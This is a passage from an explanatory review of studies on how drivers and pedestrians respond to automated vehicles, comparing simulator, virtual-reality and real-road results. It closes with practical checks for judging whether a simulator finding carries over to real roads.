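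Aramrattana et al. and Soni et al. also found that some people moved closer to AVs while others moved further away. Participants in the Dutch field test split evenly, but this would also be expected if AVs had no effect, because a person's average headway varies a little from drive to drive. In Gothenburg, 34 of 36 comparisons between a person's drive among AVs and their drive among human-driven cars showed a significant difference. But those tests used many measurements from each short drive, so two drives among identical cars might have differed just as often. The experiment had no repeated drives to check this.

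The equipment in the Dutch test also made small effects hard to detect. Each satellite receiver was accurate to about 4 metres, a distance covered in 0.27 seconds at the average speed of about 53 km/h. That is nearly twice the difference Wen and colleagues found in real traffic. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that people follow both kinds of car equally closely.

### Why recorded traffic does not settle the question

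The Waymo recordings come from real roads with real danger, so the 0.15-second difference might seem to be the correct answer. Jiao and colleagues explain why it may not show that people treat AVs differently. They investigated three other reasons why headways might be shorter behind AVs, and found in the Lyft data that all three contributed:

- People may have followed AVs and human-driven cars in different traffic conditions.
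- AVs may vary less from one another, or from one moment to the next, than human drivers do.
- AVs may typically drive in a different way, for example by accelerating more gently.

An invented example shows how the first of these works. Suppose people keep 1.8 seconds behind any car in steady traffic, and 2.8 seconds while they are catching up after a traffic light. If 70 per cent of the recordings behind AVs come from steady traffic, the average headway behind AVs is 2.1 seconds. If only 50 per cent of the recordings behind human-driven cars come from steady traffic, the average behind those cars is 2.3 seconds. The AVs appear to have shortened headways by 0.2 seconds, although drivers followed both kinds of car in the same way.

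The other two reasons involve the car ahead. A driver following an erratic car needs extra room in case it brakes suddenly. Behind a steadier car she can safely move closer, whether or not she knows that a computer is driving it. Whether drivers respond to the steadiness or to knowing the car is automated may not matter for a traffic forecast, since the road can carry more cars either way, but it matters a great deal for predicting whether a warning label on AVs would change how people drive.

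Saljoqi and colleagues show indirectly how an average can change while drivers' rules stay the same. They recorded 160 people driving among human-like cars in a simulator, used the data to set up virtual drivers in a traffic model, and then added AVs to the model. The virtual drivers' average headway fell as the share of AVs rose to 75 per cent, whether the AVs followed at 1 second or at 3. The virtual drivers' rules did not include attitudes to AVs and never changed, so the fall must have come from the changed traffic. The researchers call this behavioural adaptation, but no person in their experiment had encountered an AV.

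A researcher can remove these differences in a simulator by showing the same lead car, moving the same way in the same traffic, first as an AV and then as an ordinary car. The Waymo recordings show how a real AV drove, which researchers otherwise have to guess when they program a simulated one. It would make sense to base the simulated AV's driving on the recordings, then use the simulator to find out why people respond as they do.

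### Pulling out in front of an automated car

A driver who is following another car controls the distance between them. When she pulls out in front of a car, she relies partly on its driver to slow down if she has misjudged the gap. Someone who believes that AVs always brake in time might therefore accept smaller gaps in front of them, even if she follows them no more closely than other cars.

TRL's *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017) reports a simulator trial of this idea. TRL, a British transport research company, ran the trial for GATEway, a project on AVs in Greenwich, London. Sixty people each completed ten short drives. In four of them, they waited at a junction while 20 cars crossed in front at 20 mph, with gaps that grew from 0.5 to 6.5 seconds. Either 20 or 80 per cent of the cars were AVs, which participants could recognise by a roof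 sensor. An information sheet had told them that AVs avoid risk and obey traffic law, but the AVs moved exactly like the other cars.

People accepted an average gap of 4.62 seconds when there were few AVs and 4.42 seconds when there were many, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). It made no difference whether the car they pulled out in front of was an AV. Participants didn't seek out AVs either. AVs made up 18 per cent of the cars they pulled out in front of when 20 per cent of all the cars were AVs, and 82 per cent when 80 per cent were.

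This pattern is strange if people were relying on AVs to brake, because the gap should then have been smaller in front of AVs in particular. Perhaps participants formed a general impression of the traffic and didn't check each car. Several said they were too busy judging the gap to notice what kind of car was coming. The result may also be chance, since the researchers tested several measures and this one was barely statistically significant. However, the comparison between types of car was weak, because in the two drives with few AVs, only 20 of 109 successful crossings were in front of one.

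The Dutch field test produced a clearer effect. Soni and colleagues had each participant sit in their own car beside a straight road near Rozenburg while the same professional driver approached in a Toyota Prius at 40 km/h. For some runs, the team put a dummy sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on the side, and the driver held the bottom of the steering wheel to make his hands harder to see. Participants indicated significantly shorter critical gaps when the car appeared automated.

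For safety, participants in the Dutch test stayed parked and lowered a hand at the last moment when they would still have pulled out. The test used a real car on a real road but recorded only an intention, while the GATEway simulator recorded people driving into a gap. Neither fully measured what a driver does in front of a real AV, though the simulator arguably captured the decision itself better.

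| | GATEway simulator trial | Dutch field test |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 men and 27 women | 18 men |
| Approaching traffic | 20 cars in a row at 20 mph (32 km/h) | One car at 40 km/h |
| Task | Drive across a junction | Lower a hand at the last moment to pull out |
| Information about AVs | AVs avoid risk and obey the law | None at first, then praise or a warning |
| Gap in front of an AV | No smaller than in front of other cars, but slightly smaller with many AVs about | Smaller than in front of the same car without its AV markings |

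What people were told about the AV may explain some of the disagreement. Before the last three runs with the AV, the Dutch team told half of the participants that it drove very safely and could predict what others would do. The other half read that it sometimes failed to detect its surroundings. The average gap fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds in the first group but hardly changed in the second, from 6.72 to 6.54 seconds.

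Praise seems to have made people bolder, but the two groups' gaps differed by more than 2 seconds before they read anything, and neither group changed by that much afterwards. The group with the longer gaps also had more room to shorten them as it became familiar with the task. The warning may have had little effect because participants could see a person in the driver's seat. They said they were confident that he would take over if something went wrong. A warning about a driverless taxi might well have more effect, because nobody would be in the driver's seat to take over.

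Being in a hurry probably also affects how drivers behave around AVs. Some GATEway participants said that they had treated both kinds of car alike but would pull out in front of an AV if they were late. In a German simulator study by Trende and others (2019), which Soni and colleagues summarise, 17 drivers under time pressure were more likely to accept a gap in front of an AV than in front of a human-driven car. The GATEway trial tried to frustrate participants by starting with gaps that were too small to use, but none of them had to arrive anywhere on time. The trial may therefore have underestimated how often drivers would take advantage of AVs in the rush hour.

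### Overtaking

In the other six GATEway drives, participants were stuck behind a car doing 25 mph on a dual carriageway. Two cars came past in the outside lane, 24 metres apart, and participants could pull out between them or wait for both to pass. They pulled into the gap in only 45 of 360 drives. This included 21 of the 120 drives in which the second car was an obvious AV, 15 of the 120 in which it was a less obvious one, and 9 of the 120 in which it was human-driven.

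Participants were twice as likely to pull out in front of an AV as in front of a human-driven car. TRL did not consider the numbers large enough for a firm conclusion, and four people accounted for nearly half of the pull-outs. One of the four pulled out in front of the AV every time and never in front of the human-driven car. He said that AVs "dropped back when you pull out". The researchers had programmed the human-driven cars to slow down in the same way, but he could not have known this because he had never pulled out in front of one.

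In the Dutch test, people overtook the Prius after it slowed from 60 to 40 km/h. They returned to their lane closer in front of it when it was marked as an AV. In the AV runs, the average headway on returning was 1.7 seconds before participants received any information and 1.3 seconds for those who had read that the AV was safe. How closely people followed before overtaking, how far to the side they passed, and how long they took did not change significantly.

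Soni and colleagues point out that people took less room only when the AV was behind them and could be expected to react. When they were behind or beside it, they had to keep a safe distance themselves. This explanation fits the results well. A simulator study could test it directly by telling people that an AV reacts slowly to cars in front of it but otherwise drives perfectly. If people then took larger gaps in front of the AV but followed it at the same distance, the explanation would be much stronger.

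### What people report after months among driverless cars

The experiments above lasted hours at most, and few of their participants could have had much experience with AVs. In *It's just another car driving* (2025), Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed 52 people in American cities where driverless cars were already operating. Most of those who drove encountered AVs at least once a week, and some every day.

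| What people described | Number of the 52 who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Being more cautious or hesitant | 19 |
| Waiting for the AV to go first | 17 |
| Keeping more distance from it | 15 |
| Speeding up to overtake it | 10 |
| Taking advantage of it, for example by cutting in or stepping out | 10 |

More people described being cautious around AVs than taking advantage of them, which seems to contradict the shorter gaps in the Dutch field test and the shorter headways in recorded traffic. But the counts only cover what people brought up in open conversation, so they don't show how common each behaviour is. Someone who didn't mention cutting in front of AVs may still do it, and the same person may hang back from an AV on one street and cut in on another. People may also be more willing to describe themselves as careful than as pushy. The answers cover walking and cycling as well as driving,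 and some concern Teslas with a person at the wheel.

The sample was also unusual. Seven people came from an online forum about self-driving cars, two more came through those seven, and an agency recruited the rest. People who agree to spend 45 minutes talking about AVs probably have stronger views on them than other drivers do.

The interviews are more useful for learning people's reasons. Drivers who kept away from AVs often said they couldn't tell whether an AV had seen them or what it would do next. Twenty-seven participants had seen or heard of AVs getting stuck, and a driver who expects the car in front to stop for no obvious reason has good reason to leave more space. Drivers who took advantage of AVs tended to be confident that the AVs would give way. One, who often rode in driverless taxis, found them "very easy to cut" off when merging because they always gave way.

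If confidence comes from experience, drivers may become bolder as AVs become familiar, and a simulator study of newcomers would capture only their first reaction. In the Dutch field test, participants who followed the AV for a while before overtaking left less headway in front of it over successive encounters. This hints at growing confidence, but it could also reflect practice at the same manoeuvre on the same road. Researchers would need to measure the same drivers over months, near both AVs and ordinary cars, to find out whether they had learned something about AVs in particular.

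## Pedestrians near automated cars: virtual results against real results

A pedestrian who steps out in front of an AV relies on it to slow down, as does a driver who pulls out in front of one, but the pedestrian has no car to protect her if it doesn't. Researchers therefore rarely let people walk in front of a moving car, even on a closed road. According to *Investigating pedestrian crossing decision with autonomous cars in virtual reality* (2023), Joisten and colleagues (2020) did not let participants step in front of the car in their crossing study, even though it only appeared to be automated. Most evidence about crossing near AVs comes from virtual streets and videos.

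### How researchers study crossing

Video is the cheapest method, so researchers can afford large samples. Participants watch a car approach and press a key when they would cross. *Wait or cross?* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026) showed virtual-reality clips of automated truck convoys to 603 people, who accepted an average gap of 5.35 seconds.

A headset lets participants turn their heads and walk, but it hides their own bodies, so they see a body only if trackers on their hands and feet control a virtual one. In a projection room, people can see their own feet, but Ye and colleagues point out that the screens and projectors are expensive and take up a lot of space.

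With any of this equipment, researchers can record which gap a person accepts and how safe she says she felt. If she can move, they can also record when she steps into the road, how fast she walks and how long she looks at the car. They use her timing and speed to calculate a safety margin, which is the time between her leaving the car's path and the car reaching that point.

Participants signal their decision to cross in various ways. *Test and Evaluation Methods for Human-Machine Interfaces of Automated Vehicles*, a collection of papers from 2019 and 2020, describes experiments in which people held down a space bar when they felt safe to cross, stepped off a pavement with hidden pressure sensors, or wore a motion-capture suit that recorded hesitant movements.

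Pressing a button is not equivalent to walking. In *Comparison of Methods to Evaluate the Influence of an Automated Vehicle's Driving Behavior* (Fuest, Schmidt and Bengler, 2020), from the same collection, people wearing headsets did both. When a virtual AV braked gently to let them cross, they typically took 4.5 seconds to press a button showing that they had understood, but 7.2 seconds to step into the road. The walk needed to trigger the second measurement was only about a metre, too short to account for the whole delay.

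The extra time in the walking task improved participants' decisions. When the AV braked late and hard, 11 of 37 people misread it in the button task, but only one did in the walking task. A button press records a first impression, which people may revise before they put themselves in danger.

### The same driving on a test track, in a headset and on video

Fuest and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether different methods give the same answer. They recruited 34 people for a test track with a real BMW and a hidden driver, 37 for a headset showing a virtual BMW, and 46 for videos of both. Each participant stood at the roadside while the car approached at 28.5 km/h, and pressed a button once they recognised whether it would let them go first.

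| What the car did | Test track | Headset | Video of real car | Video of virtual car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braked gently from 40 metres away and stopped | 100% | 97% | 89% | 96% |
| Braked hard from 15 metres away and stopped | 23% | 70% | 39% | 36% |
| Kept its speed and drove past | 97% | 97% | 93% | 98% |
| Slowed as if to stop, then drove on | 29% | 60% | 68% | 72% |

The percentages show how often people read the car correctly. With all four methods, people read clear driving correctly more often than unclear driving, and they also rated it better. But how serious the confusion was depended on the method. The late-braking car was harder to understand in the videos than in the headset, while the car that slowed and then drove on was easier, so no single correction would convert video results into track results.

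Fuest and colleagues treat the track results as the most realistic, but part of the difference comes from how soon people answered. The late-braking car braked about 3.2 seconds after timing started. On the track, people typically needed 3.3 seconds to decide that a car travelling at a steady speed would go first, so many of them had probably decided before the late-braking car gave any sign of stopping.

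People wearing the headset were more inclined to wait. Of the 26 who judged the late-braking car correctly, 9 pressed the button only after it had stopped, and 5 had no usable time. Without those 14, at least 12 of the remaining 23 (52 per cent) were right, still more than twice the share on the track. The track participants were older on average (41 against 27) and could hear the engine, so the headset may not explain all of the remaining gap.

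When the car slowed and then drove on, people on the track said they would have crossed by mistake in 23 per cent of trials, compared with 16 per cent in the headset. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, a designer who tested only in virtual reality would underestimate the danger. However, *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026) cites a comparison that found only minor differences between video, virtual reality and a hidden-driver car.

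### A real automated car and its virtual copy

For *Behavioural Gap Assessment of Human-Vehicle Interaction in Real and Virtual Reality-Based Scenarios* (2024), Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues used a car that really drove itself, with a backup driver on board. Eighteen people walked across a marked crossing at the University of Alcalá in Spain, and across a virtual copy of it seen through a headset.

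The participant stood with her back to the road and turned round when the car was about 40 metres away. She had to take two or three steps to see past parked vehicles. The car approached at 30 km/h and always stopped, braking at either 0.9 or 1.8 m/s². In half of the trials, a display on the front of the car shone red and then turned green early in the braking to show that the car had detected her.

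| Effect | Real car | Virtual copy |
|---|---|---|
| With gentle braking, people decided to cross while the car was further away | Yes | Yes |
| With gentle braking, the display made them decide earlier still | Yes | Yes |
| With hard braking, the display made them decide earlier | No clear effect | Yes |
| The display reduced the time they spent looking at the car | Yes | Yes |
| The display made them feel safer | Yes | Yes |
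| Without the display, gentle braking made them feel safer | Yes | No clear effect |

Most of the effects went in the same direction in virtual reality as with the real car. But when the display was off, people watched the virtual car for longer, let it come closer before deciding to cross, and felt less safe than in front of the real one. These differences largely disappeared when the display was on. Whether the display was on or off, people in virtual reality looked at the car for longer while crossing and walked slightly more slowly.

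This pattern makes the display look more useful than it is, because its benefit is measured against trials without it, in which the headset made participants unusually hesitant. In terms of relative validity, the virtual test got the direction of the effect right for gentle braking but probably exaggerated its size. For hard braking, it showed an effect that did not clearly appear on the road.

Martín Serrano and colleagues suggest dimming the virtual display so that it stands out no more than the real one, and letting participants practise crossing in traffic. Half of them had never worn a headset. The image also refreshed only 15 to 20 times a second, which may have made the car's movement harder to judge.

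The sample was too small to show that the display has no effect under hard braking on a real road. The researchers also combined several significance tests into an overall measure of the gap between real and virtual behaviour, using a method that assumes the tests are independent. The tests weren't independent, because the same 18 people supplied all the data and anyone who hesitates longer also lets the car get closer, so the combined result looks more certain than it is.

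### Do people accept smaller gaps in virtual reality?

Other comparisons appear to contradict one another. Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues (2021), in *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments*, tested 30 people on a track, 30 in a projection room and 30 in a headset, with gaps of 1 to 5 seconds between two cars. Feldstein and Dyszak (2020), in *Road crossing decisions in real and virtual environments*, tested the same 30 people with a real car and a virtual one. Angulo and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstration of virtual reality simulation as a tool for understanding and evaluating pedestrian safety*, compared crossings of a real street with crossings of its virtual copy.

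| Study | What people did | Real setting | Virtual setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | Stepped forward if the gap was large enough | Accepted 47.5% of gaps | 45.0% in the projection room, 36.0% in the headset |
| Feldstein and Dyszak | Stepped back when it was no longer safe to cross | Car about 2.8 s away | Car about 2 s away |
| Angulo and colleagues | Crossed between cars | Median gap of 8.05 s | Median gap of 8.20 s |
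| Martín Serrano and colleagues | Crossed in front of a stopping car, without a display | Car further away | Car closer |

People seem more cautious in the headset in the first of these experiments and bolder in the second. Schneider and colleagues suggest that virtual reality makes people slower to decide anything. Someone who hesitates stays on the kerb in both tasks, which looks like caution when she is asked to step forward but counts as willingness to cross when she is asked to step back. If she took 0.8 seconds longer to decide, that alone would produce the difference in the table, even if her idea of a safe gap had not changed. Hesitation also explains why the virtual car at Alcalá was closer when people set off.

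Another cause is that people judge virtual cars by distance more than by time. A 4-second gap is about 33 metres at 30 km/h and 56 metres at 50 km/h, so the faster car looks safer to anyone who ignores its speed. Feldstein and Dyszak found that people relied on time in front of the real car but on distance in the headset. In the experiment by Schneider and colleagues, people accepted significantly more gaps in front of faster cars in both simulators. On the track, the same tendency was weaker and could have been due to chance. The displays' limited resolution may be responsible, because it makes a distant car's speed hard to see.

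A study that uses only one vehicle speed won't reveal this problem, but it could badly distort the results of a study on how fast AVs should approach a crossing. People might seem content with a fast car only because they have misjudged when it will arrive.

People can accept the same share of gaps but cross less safely. Those in the projection room accepted almost as many gaps as those on the track, but typically stepped forward 0.4 to 0.5 seconds later. If they had walked at their normal speed, the second car would have hit them in 11.5 per cent of the crossings they began, compared with 3.8 per cent on the track and 2.8 per cent in the headset. The room had no image projected on the floor, so the first car disappeared as it passed in front of them, which may have delayed them.

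The type of simulator does not have a consistent effect either. In *A Comparison of Head-Mounted Displays vs. Large-Screen Displays* (Mallaro, Rahimian and colleagues, 2017), people walked all the way across a virtual road, and those in headsets accepted smaller gaps in traffic than those in a projection room. Schneider and colleagues found the opposite, but their participants took only one step. People who walk all the way across can hurry if they misjudge a gap, so they may accept a smaller one.

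The close match in the study by Angulo and colleagues is encouraging, particularly as walking speeds were similar too. But a median accepted gap of 8 seconds depends partly on the traffic. Most gaps on a quiet street are long, so the gaps people accept there tend to be long too. The median is therefore a poor guide to the shortest gap they would have accepted.

Using a real car does not guarantee realistic decisions. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), Soni and Fox had 27 people each cross 20 times in front of a small AV that was not programmed to always give way. For safety, it moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to place one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to match. The researchers fitted a model that expresses how much participants wanted to avoid a collision as an equivalent amount of lost time. In the best fit, participants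 acted as if being hit were no worse than losing 3 seconds.

Earlier laboratory and virtual-reality experiments had also produced implausibly low costs, so the headset alone can't explain them. Soni and Fox suggest that people may have been trying to avoid an uncomfortably close car more than a collision. A passenger could also stop the vehicle at any moment. He did so three times, and all three pedestrians said afterwards that they had been testing him.

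### What external displays do in virtual traffic

Many researchers have used virtual reality to test external displays (often called eHMIs, for external human-machine interfaces), usually with one pedestrian and one AV. Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, tested whether one design would work for several kinds of road user. Forty people aged 21 to 30 wore a headset and each took three roles. They walked freely as pedestrians, used a gaming wheel and pedals as drivers, and, as cyclists, rode a real bicycle on a stand while a fan blew air at them.

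Each person completed 18 short scenes, half of them with a cyan light band around the AV that blinked when it gave way. Some scenes had only vehicles nearby, some had people standing at the roadside, and in others a cyclist or pedestrian crossed the participant's path.

People preferred the AV with the light in every role. On a scale from −3 to 3, their feeling of safety averaged 1.62 with it and 0.64 without it. Trust rose from 2.97 to 3.72 out of 5, and they found the task less mentally demanding. What they did changed much less consistently:

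| Role | Time before entering the road or junction, without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 15.05 s | 13.79 s |
| Cyclist | 18.84 s | 20.24 s |
| Pedestrian | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The display made drivers quicker and cyclists slower. Cyclists looked at the AV more in some scenes when it had the display, so they may have slowed down to read the signal. But several other things could have affected their times, including the bicycle simulator's brakes, which participants criticised as too slow.

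The timing of the scene may have hidden an effect of the light on pedestrians. The AV that was going to stop for them did so only after 18 seconds, but in two of the three traffic conditions they entered the road after an average of 13 or 14 seconds. If both times started from the same moment, many pedestrians had stepped out before the light could help them.

The ratings have a different weakness. Colley and colleagues write that they did not explain the display because they wanted to see whether people understood it intuitively. But before each scene with a display, participants read that the light would blink when the vehicle intended to let them cross. Before the other scenes, they read that the AV would not communicate in this way. They therefore knew what the light meant and could guess which version the researchers hoped they would prefer.

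### Why the effect may shrink on a real street

In a typical experiment, the participant knows that an AV is coming, has read about its display and has little else to look at. A pedestrian on a busy street may be watching a bus in the far lane or a cyclist coming the other way. She can't tell from a light that means "I am giving way" whether the car is stopping for her, someone further along the kerb or a red light. Sunlight may make the light hard to see, and a parked van may hide it.

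Suppose a display makes people step off the kerb one second sooner if they see it and know what it means. In a laboratory where everybody has read the instructions, the average effect is one second. If only half of the people on a street look at the display in time, and 60 per cent of those understand it, the average falls to 0.3 seconds. A study on that street would need about 11 times as many people to detect the effect.

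More traffic may also make a signal from one car less relevant. In *Ranking Crossing Scenario Complexity for eHMIs Testing*, participants said traffic from both sides made them feel rushed and that finding a gap took more concentration. A green light on the nearest car could be harmful if it encouraged pedestrians to step out without checking the next lane. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) used eye tracking in virtual reality to study how displays interfere with crossing on multi-lane streets, but warns that repeated trials may have made its traffic more predictable than real traffic.

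The experiment by Colley and colleagues is some evidence against this concern, because the display improved ratings by similar amounts whether or not other people were around. But the added distractions were mild, and the AV always gave way to the participant. *Advancing VR Simulators for Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2024) points out that staging a real crossing with several road users is complicated and potentially dangerous, so it would be difficult to test the same thing on a real street.

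The limited road evidence is less favourable to displays on automated cars than the virtual evidence. Fuest and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found benefits in studies using videos, headsets and driving simulators, but hardly any in field studies with hidden drivers. In one field study, pedestrians did not realise that a cyan light bar on the car's roof had anything to do with them.

Displays did help in some tests with real cars, including the one at Alcalá and the one by Habibovic and colleagues, in which pedestrians felt calmer when the car had a light. In both tests, people had learned what the signal meant. The public could learn too, especially if every manufacturer used the same signal, so a weak effect today wouldn't prove that displays are useless. They also seem to be needed, since some people Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed in American cities could not tell whether a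 driverless car had detected them.

### Can virtual tests still rank designs?

Researchers who use virtual reality can reply that they don't need an effect's exact size to choose between designs. If a headset makes everyone hesitate by the same amount, the ranking of the designs won't change. The comparisons support this for large differences in driving style. Clear driving did better than unclear driving in all four versions of the experiment by Fuest and colleagues, and people crossed earlier in front of the gently braking car in both settings at Alcalá.

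The argument is weaker when the headset affects one design more than another. Low resolution probably affects two displays with different symbols equally, so a virtual test of which symbol people understand better seems reasonable. A virtual test would be a poor way to choose between two lights that differ in visibility in bright sun, because a headset cannot reproduce daylight.

Comparing a display with a change in driving style is even riskier. With the real car at Alcalá, people decided to cross earlier when it braked gently without a display than when it braked hard with one. In the headset, they said they felt safer with hard braking and a display than with gentle braking alone. The first result is about behaviour and the second is a rating, so they do not directly contradict each other. But a manufacturer that relied on the virtual ratings might pay for a display when earlier braking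 would do more to help people cross.

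## Judging whether a result carries over to real roads

A manufacturer choosing between an external display and earlier braking will rarely have a matched pair of experiments like those at Alcalá. More often it has one simulator study and must decide how much of it to believe. It helps to identify whether the study's main claim is about a direction, a ranking, a size or a frequency, because each needs different evidence.

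| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Drivers accept smaller gaps in front of marked AVs | The same measure shifts the same way with real vehicles |
| Ranking | People understand light A best, then B, then C | As for a direction, for each neighbouring pair, and no sign that the simulator favours one design |
| Size | Marking an AV shortens gaps by 0.5 s, or the average gap is 5.9 s | An equivalence test against road data, with a margin small enough for the decision |
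| Frequency | Drivers crash in 2% of take-overs | Behaviour that matches the road in absolute terms, participants who resemble real road users, and data on how often the situation occurs |

Researchers sometimes rank designs in a simulator and then recommend the best one because it "saves 0.8 seconds" or "would prevent a third of collisions". A reader can accept that the same design would do best on real roads without accepting that the benefit would be the same size there.

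### Six checks

1. Has anyone validated this measure for this task? If the researchers cite a validation study, look up what it measured. If nobody has compared the measure with real driving, treat the claim as a tentative direction until another method supports it.
2. Does the simulated AV drive like a real one? The methods section should give its speed, braking and following distance, and explain where those numbers came from. If the researchers guessed them, the claim applies only to AVs that drive that way.
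3. Did the result depend on how other people responded? If a real driver or pedestrian would probably have braked, waited or moved over, the outcome of the encounter is unreliable, though the participant's first move may still be realistic.
4. Does the result survive on the first event alone? There will be much less data, so it may no longer be statistically significant. Look for the same order and a roughly similar size.
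5. Who took part, and who dropped out? Compare the participants with the road users the claim is about. Then recalculate the result as if everyone who left would have done the opposite of what the researchers found.
6. Has another method found the same? The most useful support comes from a method with different weaknesses. A second fixed-base simulator also lacks motion and danger, whereas a film of a real junction has both.

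A study that fails one of these checks may still support a weaker claim, such as a ranking instead of a size.

### A ranking that passes

This abstract is invented:

Sixty students aged 19 to 27 wore headsets and crossed a virtual street in front of an AV travelling at 30 km/h. The AV always stopped for them, braking gently (0.9 m/s²), moderately (1.3 m/s²) or hard (1.8 m/s²). Each participant was due to cross 12 times, four at each braking rate, in random order. Six withdrew because of sickness. When participants decided to cross, the AV was on average 21 metres away with gentle braking, 17 metres with moderate braking and 12 metres with hard braking. AVs should brake gently so that pedestrians can decide sooner.

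The claim is a ranking, with gentle braking first and hard braking last.

1. Validation: the Alcalá experiment used the same measure at 0.9 and 1.8 m/s², and people decided earlier with gentle braking in front of both the real car and its virtual copy. It did not include a middle rate, but there is no obvious reason for 1.3 m/s² to fall outside the other two.
2. The AV: its braking rates cover the range that the real automated car used at Alcalá.
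3. Other people: each participant met one programmed car, and a real AV runs on a program too. Other people would matter mainly if a driver behind lost patience and overtook while the AV slowed down over 39 metres. The claim is therefore safest for streets where overtaking is impossible.
4. First event: suppose the full paper reports the first crossings separately, with 20 people for each braking rate. The averages are 17, 14 and 11 metres, and individual results have a standard deviation of 6 metres. A difference between two groups is then uncertain by about 4 metres either way. The order is the same, and gentle braking clearly beats hard braking, but these crossings alone can't separate moderate braking from the other two.
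5. Participants: suppose 38 of the 54 who finished decided earlier with gentle than with moderate braking, and 41 did so with moderate than with hard braking. Even if all six who left would have done the opposite, 38 of 60 is still a majority (63 per cent). The students' results may not apply to older people, who often walk more slowly.
6. Another method: on the test track used by Fuest and colleagues, people understood a real car far better when it braked early and gently than when it braked late and hard.

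The ranking of gentle, moderate and hard braking carries over to real roads, although the place of moderate braking is less certain than that of gentle or hard braking. The size of gentle braking's advantage over hard braking, 9 metres, does not carry over, because people at Alcalá let the virtual car come closer than the real one before deciding.

### A crash rate that fails

This abstract is also invented:

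> Fifty-two students began a study of Level 3 automation in a fixed-base simulator. Twelve withdrew because of sickness before the first take-over request. The other 40 each received ten requests while travelling at 120 km/h, 5 seconds before the car would hit a stationary lorry. They crashed in 24 of the 400 take-overs. Level 3 cars will therefore crash in 6 per cent of urgent take-overs on motorways.

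The 6 per cent figure is a claim about frequency, so the simulator has to reproduce absolute crash rates, and nobody has shown that this one does. Even take-over times, which are easier to validate, have differed between simulators and real cars, and the size of the difference varies from study to study. That is enough to reject the figure as an estimate for real roads, but the other checks show how far off it could be.

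The simulated car kept going at 120 km/h until the driver acted, even though it had detected the lorry 167 metres away. It could have stopped in that distance by braking at 3.3 m/s², which is much gentler than an emergency stop on a dry road. A real car that had detected the lorry would presumably brake, which would prevent many of these crashes or make them less severe.

Suppose the full paper shows that in 14 of the 24 crashes, participants swerved into a scripted car in the next lane. A real driver in that lane might have braked or moved over, but might also have been looking at a phone, so the simulator could have produced either more or fewer crashes than a real road would.

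Suppose 40 participants each receive ten take-over requests. Eight crash on the first request (20 per cent), and the remaining 360 take-overs produce another 16 crashes (about 4 per cent). The overall crash rate is 6 per cent, but it depends on how many requests the researchers chose to include. It would have been about 12 per cent if they had stopped after two. Drivers on real roads may go months between urgent requests, so the rate for the first request is probably more relevant. But with only 40 people, 8 crashes are consistent with a true rate anywhere between 9 and 36 per cent.

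Dropout adds to the uncertainty. The crash rate at the first request would be 38 per cent (20 in 52) if all 12 students who left would have crashed, and 15 per cent if none would have. The sample also included no older drivers.

Other methods offer little help in checking the simulator result. In the Swedish balloon-car experiment, none of the 33 people who received a take-over request crashed, but they had at least 9 seconds' warning, so this neither confirms nor contradicts the simulator result.

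To estimate how many crashes to expect, a regulator would need to know how often urgent takeover requests happen as well as how often they end in a crash. At the same crash rate per request, one request every 1,000 kilometres would lead to a hundred times as many crashes as one every 100,000. The study supports the narrower claim that some young drivers in this simulator failed to avoid a lorry with 5 seconds' warning, especially the first time.

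### Why correction factors seldom travel

One could try to correct a simulator result by multiplying it by a correction factor, which is the value on the road divided by the value in the simulator. For example, if a simulator gives a mean take-over time of 3.0 seconds, and another study found that times were 30 per cent shorter on the road than in its simulator, the factor is 0.7 and the corrected time is 2.1 seconds.

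That 2.1 seconds is a guess. The 30 per cent came from Eriksson's comparison of unhurried take-overs in another simulator and in a Tesla, and the drivers and controls differed between the two. Eriksson also compared medians, and a few very slow drivers can raise a mean without changing the median.

Multiplying is also a guess. Eriksson's medians differed by 1.48 seconds, so one could equally subtract that from 3.0 seconds and get about 1.5. In the Swedish test with traffic cones, take-over times nearly matched a prediction based mostly on simulator data, which would suggest not adjusting the 3.0 seconds at all.

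A correction factor may not even carry over from one type of road to another in the same simulator. In the experiment by Knapper and colleagues, people's speed in town was about 0.87 times as high on the road as in the simulator. Applying that factor to their simulated motorway speed of 104.3 km/h gives about 90 km/h, but they drove at about 101 km/h on the real motorway. Multiplying every design's score by the same factor also leaves their ranking unchanged.

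To justify a factor, a laboratory needs road data to compare with its own simulator, collected with the same controls, the same kind of request and similar drivers. It should measure at least two conditions that produce clearly different times. If the error grows in proportion to the time, the laboratory should multiply by a factor, and if the error is constant, it should subtract a fixed amount. It should then test the correction by predicting the result in another condition, one it left out of the calculation.

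The corrected value also has to include the uncertainty in the factor. If the errors in the factor and the simulator value are independent, they combine like this:

relative error of corrected value = √(relative error of factor² + relative error of simulator value²)

Suppose local data give a correction factor of 0.75 with a standard error of 4.8 per cent, and the simulator's mean of 3.0 seconds has a standard error of 3.3 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a corrected time of 2.25 seconds, with a standard error of 5.8 per cent and a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2.0 to 2.5 seconds.

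### A small check on the road

A laboratory that can't afford a full validation study can run the mildest condition of its experiment on the road and see whether the simulator predicted the result. Suppose it has timed responses to three take-over requests: a routine one on a clear road, one with a slow lorry ahead and one with a stationary lorry ahead. The routine request is safe enough to repeat on a quiet road in a car with a hidden driver. In the simulator, 40 people took an average of 3.4 seconds to respond to this request.

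1. Before anyone drives, the researchers write down the predicted average (3.4 seconds) and the largest error they would accept (0.5 seconds). They also record exactly when the clock stops and which trials they will exclude, because it is easy to find reasons for discarding awkward results afterwards.
2. They recruit 24 new people and test each one both in the simulator and on the road, half of them starting on the road. Inviting the original participants back would be easier, but they have already practised, and practice makes people faster.
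3. They use the same request and the same controls in both settings.
4. They calculate the average difference between each person's two times, with a 90 per cent confidence interval.

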